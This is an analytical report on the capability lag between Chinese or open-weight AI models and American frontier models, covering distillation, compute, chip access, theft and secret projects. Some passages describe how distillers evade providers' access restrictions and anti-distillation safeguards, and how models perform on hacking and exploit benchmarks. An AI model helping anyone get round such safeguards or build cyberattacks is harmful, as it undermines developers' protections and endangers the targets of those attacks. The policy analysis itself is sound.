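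Estimates of how far Kimi K3 lags behind the leaders vary widely depending on the test. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which its developer, Moonshot AI, published results. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking that gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, about a third of the lag on ECI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking, for which Moonshot AI had published no results.

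Some errors make followers look worse than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested. Testers who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer often run its model through another company, whose software may not run it perfectly. The choice of prompt can also matter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. These errors probably do not explain the whole difference between public and private tests, because CAISI ran both Chinese models on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

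### Models finished long before release

The estimates above all measure the time between releases, but a developer may finish a model months before releasing it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

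The lag between finished models is

lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader and the follower wait equally long to release their models, the delays cancel out. But suppose the leader waits 114 days (3.7 months), the follower waits one month, and the follower's matching model comes out four months after the leader's. The real lag is then 4 + 3.7 − 1 = 6.7 months. Nobody outside the companies knows most of these delays, though scaling01 believes that American developers test for safety more thoroughly and that this could add about a month. The error can be even larger if a leader never releases its best model, because Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results.

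Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. GPT-4's delay was almost twice as long as the one they assume for Mythos, so longer delays cannot explain why followers seem to be catching up faster now.

### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

Estimates disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025 for open-weight models released between January and September. Epoch AI's average for all open-weight models rose from 3.5 months to 4, a change well within the margin of error. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has since grown to around nine months on private tests.

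Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that followers are getting quicker, concluding that catch-up time has halved with each era of language models. They define three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. For reasoning models, they count 8.5 months from o1-preview to an updated R1 in May 2025. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2.

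That is a strong conclusion to draw from three eras, and it depends on their choice of tests. The first version of R1 had beaten o1-preview on the AIME mathematics test after four months, so on that measure the agent era was no faster. They also measure when a follower matches the first model of an era, and by then the leaders usually have better models. Although Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on their tests, they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

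The timing of measurements can by itself create a trend in the lag. The lag shrinks when a follower releases a new model, then grows as the leaders release theirs. Institutes tend to test a follower's model soon after its release, when the lag is shortest. Epoch AI avoids this in its 2026 estimate by averaging the lag across every day.

All these estimates are also backward-looking, measuring how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A state that has just discovered a rival's new model would want a forecast of how long it will take to match that model. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on ECI and, by extending the trend of the best Chinese models, forecasts that they will reach that score in March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3. The separate trends of Moonshot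 AI and Z.ai each give just under nine months. These forecasts depend on a converted score and assume a linear trend, so they could easily be wrong by several months. The two lags differ because the forecast includes the time the follower needs to match any large jump the leader has just made.

### How much capability is a month worth?

Researchers often measure an AI model's capability by the length of task it can do, meaning the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. If this length doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader can do tasks longer by a factor of

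2^(*L*/*D*)

If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader can. In software engineering, scaling01 puts the current doubling time at about four months, and at that rate the same lag is a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. If the leader's model can do a 16-hour task, the follower's can do an 8-hour task with the seven-month doubling time, but one of less than 5 hours with the four-month doubling time. The table gives the factor for other lags.

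| Lag | Length doubles every 7 months | Length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 |

When progress speeds up, the gap in capability therefore grows even if the lag in months stays constant. It can grow even if the lag shrinks. The middle of AISI's range fell from 8 months to 5.5. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four over the same period, the leader's advantage in task length would have risen from a factor of 2.2 to 2.6.

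A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in test scores. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the best models improved from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If that improvement was steady, a seven-month lag amounts to about 36 percentage points.

The gap in capability may not have grown. In ECI points it has hardly changed, from an average of 7 up to October 2025 to 8 in early 2026, and the margins of error overlap. The four-month doubling time comes from software tasks and may not hold elsewhere. But if it does hold, a follower now has to catch up within four months, instead of seven, to stay within a factor of two of the leader.

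## How do followers catch up, and how much of it is distillation?

Followers have stayed within months of the frontier although the leaders have far more computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Something must make up for much of that shortage, and American officials and companies usually say it is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is probably the most useful shortcut followers have. But the best-known estimate, that it halves the American lead, depends on how much more compute the Americans have, and published figures for that range from 5 to 16 times.

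A state trying to cheat on an agreement could take some routes to the frontier alone, but others would require a leader that keeps publishing or selling its work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer draw roughly this distinction, separating China's own chips, talent and data from everything derived from the United States. Epoch AI asks instead whether a route helps followers more than leaders. A technique that helps both equally would leave a tenfold compute gap just as large.

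### Routes that leaders can use too

A follower can invent its own methods, which is the only way it could pass the leader. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, an essay on China's AI industry, Chinese developers lead the world in research on making models more efficient. One example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Having little compute may even help, because a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

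Epoch AI still expects that if either group innovates faster, it will be the leaders. They have more chips for the large experiments needed to test new methods, and they can outbid followers for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Some inventions, such as the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), also work better at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that a handful of such inventions account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If they do, companies with more chips gain more from the same discovery.

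Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given capability, but also lets the developers with the most compute reach new capabilities first. Suppose a discovery makes training ten times as efficient. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can now match the leader's old model, but the leader can adopt the discovery too, and then its next model is as far ahead as before. Efficiency is improving very fast. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a rough forecast of about 20-fold over the next year. These gains reduce the compute needed to catch up, but they don't make it any easier to overtake the leader.

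Followers and leaders can also copy each other's published methods or work out unpublished ones. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Leaders read followers' papers too, and can inspect any model with open weights. Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

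Sometimes the follower copies only the goal. *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The company had been looking for something important to do and had considered nuclear fusion and air taxis.

Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that an important trade secret in AI may be a single sentence, which a researcher can remember and take to a new employer. Researchers move in both directions between leaders and followers, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leaders probably gain more talent than they lose, but they also have more secrets that departing researchers could take with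 them.

### What gets cheaper for those who wait

Open-weight models help followers much more than leaders, since a company with a better model gains little from a worse one. Skipping the first large training run mostly benefits developers who are far behind. China's best companies can't reach the closed American frontier by downloading open-weight models, because they make the leading ones themselves. But a newcomer with few chips can get within about four months of the frontier on Epoch AI's index just by downloading one. Whether that continues depends on a few companies' plans. Alibaba, for example, showed signs in early 2026 of keeping more of its models closed.

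Training material also gets cheaper over time. Developers now buy specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check, such as a faulty program and the tests it should pass. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that leading companies pay a premium for the newest ones, and that sellers often offer them to others months later for much less. Followers benefit from these lower prices because the leader can't wait for them.

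Followers could also commission such data at home. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, thinks China has plenty of experts who could write training examples as good as those American companies buy. He works at Zyphra, an AI developer that trains on other models' outputs, and suspects that Chinese companies do the same because it is much cheaper and less trouble than managing people.

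### Foreign chips and theft

Chinese companies also ease their compute shortage directly by using American chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that these will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Companies buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just below the export limits. Smugglers bring in others, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth.

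Renting chips is the largest channel. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling certain chips directly to Chinese companies, but did not stop those companies from using the same chips in data centres abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. An inspector looking only at data centres inside China would have missed that run.

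Without foreign chips, the compute gap between Chinese and American companies would be wider. But chips don't inherently favour followers, because American companies are also short of them and buy whatever doesn't go to China.

Theft helps only the thief, and the most valuable target is a model's weights. Whoever has them has the model's capabilities without the staff, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, which would be difficult but not impossible for an intruder to copy out. Toner lists several thefts from American companies, none of which involved weights. In 2023 an attacker stole information about OpenAI's methods from its internal communications. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them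 about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers.

### How distillation works

Distillation as such is an ordinary technique. Google distils its large Gemini models into the smaller and cheaper Flash versions, for instance. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission. The stronger model is the teacher and the one in training is the student. A developer would typically proceed like this:

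1. It collects prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and records the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if that is visible.
3. It filters the answers, using a program or another model to throw out those that are wrong or badly written.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the rest, which means continuing the student's training on this small, chosen set.
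5. It then improves the student further with reinforcement learning.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case of distillation in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

During fine-tuning, the student reads the teacher's answer one token at a time and tries to predict the next. Training adjusts its weights to reduce

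loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(next token | question and earlier tokens)

where *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p* is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for all the possible answers. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the text, so what people now call distillation is mostly a way of producing training data.

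The student learns quickly because the teacher's solution provides a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives only one score for a whole attempt. Leaders have no stronger model to learn from, so they have to use the slower method. According to an analysis in the Hindustan Times, American companies now devote more than half their computing resources to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower who distils the resulting model gets part of the benefit without using that much computing.

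### What smaller models learned from R1

The best public evidence on distillation comes from DeepSeek. After training R1, the company used 800,000 examples of R1's output to fine-tune smaller open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI lists the models' scores in percent. For R1, the table counts only the parameters active for each token.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
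|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student model came within about seven points of R1 on AIME. The smallest lost most of R1's skill on AIME but still scored 83.9 percent on the easier MATH problems. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, it scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. MATH alone therefore overstates how well distillation works. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduces the initial training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score by a factor of several, and a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more.

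Fine-tuning on such data takes little compute. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas DeepSeek trained V3, R1's base model, on 3,700 times as many. One pass over 4 billion tokens with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require neither approval nor monitoring for runs below 10²² FLOP, which is more than ten times as much. Inspectors could not expect to notice such a run by its size, though the student must start from a base model already trained using far more compute.

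### What distillation leaves behind

Toner stresses that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of building a model but cannot steal a model wholesale. The student model keeps its own architecture and weights, and it learns only what the prompts draw out of the teacher. Small students tend to lose factual knowledge in particular. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on questions that require recall. Epoch AI also warns that developers may end up with models that do well on the benchmarks they targeted but less well elsewhere, which would fit the larger gaps that testers find on private tests.

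Distillation also doesn't give a follower the means to make further progress. Beren describes distilled data as mostly a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. A follower still needs environments, chips and software to run this training at scale. Chinese researchers quoted in the Hindustan Times analysis worry that if AI systems become able to build their own successors, those systems may depend on infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have built.

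This has convinced at least one large Chinese company to stop. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, barred its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would help ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to get ahead. He accepted that the company would fall behind for a while, which it can afford because it has other income. According to The Information, ByteDance also wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Both motives may be real, but ByteDance must believe that distillation works if it expects to lose ground by giving it up.

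### How much of it is going on

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which has published three sets of accusations about its model Claude.

| Report | Companies accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million), DeepSeek (150,000) | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million in about six weeks |
| September 2026 | Five Chinese firms, with Alibaba responsible for 151 million | Over 180 million in five months |

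The counts for Alibaba may overlap, so they can't simply be added. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cautions that such figures are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. The increase may partly reflect better detection by Anthropic. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a company gained from them. DeepSeek had the fewest by far in the February report, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what it takes to distil R1.

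In a disclosure described by Just Security, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek employees of writing programs to collect outputs from American models and of using intermediaries to get around its access restrictions. The other reports also describe customers hiding their identities behind resellers and large numbers of accounts.

These companies compete with cheaper Chinese models, so they have a commercial interest in attributing their rivals' success to copying. Anthropic also has a political interest. It wants Congress to treat industrial-scale distillation as severely as violations of the chip controls, and it has published a scenario for 2028 in which American policy determines whether China catches up.

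*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. Alibaba researchers, for example, reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. The documents show that the practice is common and that people in China discuss it openly, though the projects they describe are much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges. Chinese models sometimes give their name as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of distillation because a model can pick up the name from the many chatbot outputs on the web.

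Chinese officials do not deny that distillation happens. According to an American official, they defended it as a standard technique at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026 and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government policy encourages distillation for industry but does not tell companies to use American models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies are presenting a widely accepted technique as theft and a security threat.

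A White House official made a more specific accusation, that Moonshot AI distilled its model Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but offered the public no proof. ignacyr's *being second in the agi race just got way cheaper* reports Moonshot AI's reply that only 37 days separated the two releases, too few to train a leading model. That is a good reason to doubt that Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 on Fable 5 from the start, but it doesn't rule out earlier distillation from older Claude models, or fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers in the last weeks. SCSP reports that another company, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude release within a day.

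### Does the steady lag prove it?

How much distillation contributes is harder to establish than whether it happens. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Toner doubts that distillation is the largest factor. Kyle Chan concluded in written testimony to a House committee that it cannot fully explain Chinese companies' progress.

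America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* infers from timing that distillation plays a large role. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and the institute thinks a regular cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent invention. But a stable gap in compute would also produce a stable lag, as would waiting for training data to become cheap. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the compute gap has not changed much.

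### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese companies catch up. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the gap in compute, with the top American companies having access to about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP concludes that this gap alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5-month lead is close to the seven months that Epoch AI has measured on average.

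The reasoning is easier to test as a formula. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and each is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months. The lead to expect from a compute ratio *C* is then

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ *C*

Recovering 6.5 months is equivalent to two doublings, so distillation would help Chinese companies as much as quadrupling the number of chips they have now. 80,000 Hours gives the same figure.

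Much depends on *C*. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the American advantage at only five times, apparently because it compares whole countries, while IFP compares the leading companies. Epoch AI uses a gap of about ten times. The actual lead is also uncertain. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's seven because American companies wait longer to release finished models. The next table applies IFP's rate to each case. Its last two columns give the months that distillation and all the other routes together would have to account for.

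| American compute advantage | Lead to expect | Months to explain if the real lead is 7 | If it is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 times | 13.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A five-fold advantage leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain, but IFP's own ratio leaves a lot. None of these ratios measures the compute that goes into each side's best model, which matters most. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) observes that export controls can restrict a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A Chinese company with few chips can concentrate them on one model and serve fewer customers.

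IFP's evidence probably overstates how much distillation helps. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had R1's complete reasoning, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers don't usually get. The student models were also small and did best in mathematics. Epoch AI's broader evidence includes the open-weight model Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training method, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation may reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. IFP's estimate of a factor of four is consistent with that, but both estimates rely on the same R1 experiments, so one doesn't confirm the other.

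If compute puts the Americans 13 months ahead and distillation cuts that lead to 6.5, then cheap training data, leaked ideas and theft must give followers no net help. ChinaTalk's author thinks they do help, and that followers recover more than 6.5 months in total. In that case, either distillation is worth less than IFP believes or the Americans' compute should give them a lead of more than 13 months. It is plausible that distillation contributes a few months, but not that its contribution can be estimated to the nearest half-month.

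### The defences of autumn 2026

A better test may be under way, because American companies have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use programs called classifiers to flag suspicious requests. They also moved to close a loophole, discovered in August 2026, that had exposed this reasoning. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them.

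Anthropic says these measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. They may cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, which suggests it is serious about them. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both companies are reporting on themselves, and neither can count distillation it doesn't notice. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

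Even a 99 percent cut would leave a useful number of messages. Of the 180 million in the September report, 1.8 million would remain, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment. A 90 percent cut would leave 18 million. The messages would be less useful without the reasoning, but researchers have successfully trained student models on plausible reasoning reconstructed afterwards.

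Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. When a model works as a programming agent, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, so the customer sees everything it does. The customer can also check whether the code works, which makes it easy to filter out bad examples. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Alibaba both concentrated on software tasks, and ChinaTalk's author thinks this is where Chinese models are closest to American ones. Kimi K3's unusually short lag on a ranking dominated by agent and coding tasks fits that view.

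If IFP is right, a lasting end to distillation should gradually stretch the lag from 6.5 months towards 13. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reported in November 2026 that the lag might grow to nine months, from between three and six, and that DeepSeek was struggling with the new defences. But the United States tightened the rules on renting chips abroad at about the same time, and Zhipu AI reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to them. We therefore could not tell from a longer lag alone how much of the increase came from restricting distillation.

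Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* claims that completely cutting off China's access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools would extend the U.S. lead to years. IFP's rate implies a shorter lead. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. If China had to rely on its own production and had no other help, the formula would give a lead of 3.25 × log₂ 50, or about 18 months. A two-year lead would need a compute advantage of nearly 170 times.

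## Would followers catch up as fast with a secret project?

The published lags all measure how far followers are behind leaders who announce their models, sell access to them and usually disclose some of their methods. A state that trained a model in breach of an agreement would do none of this. Its rivals would have no outputs to distil, no method to copy and no proof that anyone had reached the capability, so they would probably take longer to match it. One estimate from December 2026 is that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American developers, instead of six or seven, if they could no longer follow the Americans' work. But that estimate depends on the Americans' large advantage in compute, and there is no recorded case in AI of followers catching up with a leader whose project was secret.

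### Which routes survive

| Route | What the follower needs | Behind a hidden leader |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The leader's outputs | Closed |
| Reproducing a method | A paper, a product or an announcement | Closed unless something leaks |
| Starting from open weights | A released model | Older models only |
| Buying training material late and cheaply | Suppliers who are free to resell it | Closed if the leader makes its own |
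| Hiring | Staff who know the secrets and can leave | Narrower |
| Espionage | A target that spies know about | Open |
| Independent discovery | Nothing from the leader | Open |

Secrecy may make espionage more attractive. Lohn (2026) testified to a commission of the US Congress, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, just after Anthropic had withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. He argued that China had more motive to steal the model because it had no other way to find out what the model could do. A successful theft of weights would cut the lag to almost nothing. But spies would first have to discover that a covert project existed, whereas Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so everyone knew where it was.

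A government can choose the staff of a secret project carefully and stop them from taking jobs abroad, but it can't rule out mistakes. In late March 2026, about a week before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally published nearly 2,000 source files of its programming tool Claude Code, according to an article translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. The files did not contain a model, but the mistake happened at a company with strong reasons to protect its work.

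Rivals can make the same discoveries without learning anything from the leader, but only if they are working on the same problem. Under an agreement to halt frontier training, the states that complied would have stopped most of that work. Without an agreement, independent discovery could be important. Anthropic, which has an interest in stressing how much its rivals copy, says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation. If the leader kept its model secret, rivals would lose only distillation.

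### Leaders that hid their methods

OpenAI hid how o1 worked, yet DeepSeek matched it in mathematics within four months. Academics nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Hiding a method therefore delays followers by months at most if they know what the method achieves and have the means to look for it.

In both cases the leader had made its result public. OpenAI sold access to o1, and DeepMind had entered AlphaFold 2 in a public contest, so other biologists knew how accurate its predictions were. Followers therefore knew the goal was attainable. Epoch AI compares this advantage to the four-minute mile.

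Without that knowledge, a follower has to divide its chips among many ideas, most of which will fail. We can't infer from o1 and AlphaFold 2 how long followers would have needed in that case.

### Has anyone matched Claude Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview is a closer comparison because Anthropic withheld the model itself. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model and gave a limited version to selected partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive security work. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

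The Chinese company Z.ai soon claimed to have caught up with Mythos. In June, Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported that Z.ai considered its GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos in cybersecurity. Researchers had found that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding software flaws with extra prompting. In August, The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported that the company had made a similar claim for GLM-5.3, but nobody had independently verified the new claim.

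The next table compares these models with the leading American ones. CyberGym tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn known flaws into working attacks. Z.ai reported the figures for GLM-5.3, as well as Mythos 5's scores of 83.8 percent on CyberGym and 78.0 percent on ExploitBench. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview. The other figures come from tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

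| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | — | — | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 76.2 to 78.0 |
| Simulated network attack (average steps out of 32) | 11 | 17 | — | 28.5 |

So followers may have matched Mythos at finding flaws within two to four months, but not at exploiting them. Kimi K3 took full control of its target in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. It completed the network attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

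GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model for hacking in the autumn. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before its planned late-summer release was roughly February or March 2026, so GLM-5.3 had probably not reached the level of Mythos Preview. In December, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some more months. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie had been more optimistic in June, forecasting a Chinese equivalent before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

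Eight months without a confirmed match is longer than the usual lag in hacking, but the size of the jump could explain that without any help from secrecy. If a model is seven months ahead of the trend and followers are normally about six months behind it, they should need about 13 months to match the model even when its developer hides nothing. (The resemblance to the 13 to 14 months mentioned above is a coincidence.)

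Mythos Preview was also a poor secret, because followers could study a strong public model after 16 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking skill it has seen. In June, Anthropic also released Fable 5, a safeguarded version of Mythos's successor. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days by copying Mythos Preview, so it must already have been working towards a similar capability. This is good evidence that rivals with comparable resources can independently reach similar capabilities at about the same time.

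Safeguards might be a better test than the withheld model. Public American models often refuse to write attacks, so a follower who distils them gets few examples of that skill. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is so weak at exploits. If so, Chinese models should lag further in hacking than they do overall. But AISI put GLM-5.2's lag in hacking at four to seven months, which is no longer than the usual overall lag of six or seven months.

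### The Soviet bomb and the limits of imitation

The best-known case of catching up with a secret project is the Soviet atomic bomb. The United States first tested a bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years later, in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying shortened the Soviet project by a year or two.

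In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took this secrecy as a sign that they were probably working on a bomb, and he warned Stalin. But Stalin ordered a crash programme only in August 1945, after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima. This suggests that a demonstration can do more than secret reports to make a government act, although the Soviet Union also had few resources to spare while it was fighting Germany.

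The four-year lag doesn't transfer directly to AI. Soviet engineers had to find uranium and build reactors before they could use Fuchs's information, whereas a country with enough chips could run stolen weights at once. A follower without the weights would be closer to the Soviet position, because it would still need a large cluster and the skill to train on it.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany soon matched Britain's new type of battleship, the *Dreadnought*, but China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter even though it could use cyber-espionage. Much of the knowledge needed to make such an aircraft work is in the experience of engineers and organisations, not in the plans a spy could steal.

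This fits AI only in part. Training a frontier model takes practical experience, but some of the most valuable secrets are short enough to remember, and a finished model is a file that can be copied. Lohn writes that the machines that print advanced chips are hard to build and maintain even with stolen designs, a point similar to Gilli and Gilli's. He adds that companies are now writing down more of their working knowledge so that AI agents can use it, which gives thieves more to take.

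A follower that copies also risks staying behind, as the Soviet Union did with computer chips. AI Under Heaven retells a story from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, in which a Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled American microchip and told them to copy it exactly. Miller argues that this policy condemned the Soviet Union to second place. By the time engineers had copied a chip, the Americans had a better one. AI is more like chips in this respect than like the bomb, since a copied bomb was still a working deterrent years later.

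Zhang Yiming apparently had the same worry about never overtaking when he banned distillation at ByteDance. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality. If they are right, companies that have relied on copying would be badly prepared for a leader that began keeping its work secret. DeepSeek's inventions suggest that at least some Chinese developers could make progress without a leader to copy.

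### From six or seven months to thirteen or fourteen

The estimate of the lag without following comes from a December 2026 ChinaTalk article on what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down or delayed their releases. The article adds the 6.5 months that IFP estimates distillation saves Chinese companies to the measured lag of about seven months. The total, about 13.5 months, is roughly the lead that IFP expects from compute alone.

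The estimate assumes that

- the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and capability continues to rise with compute as it has in the past;
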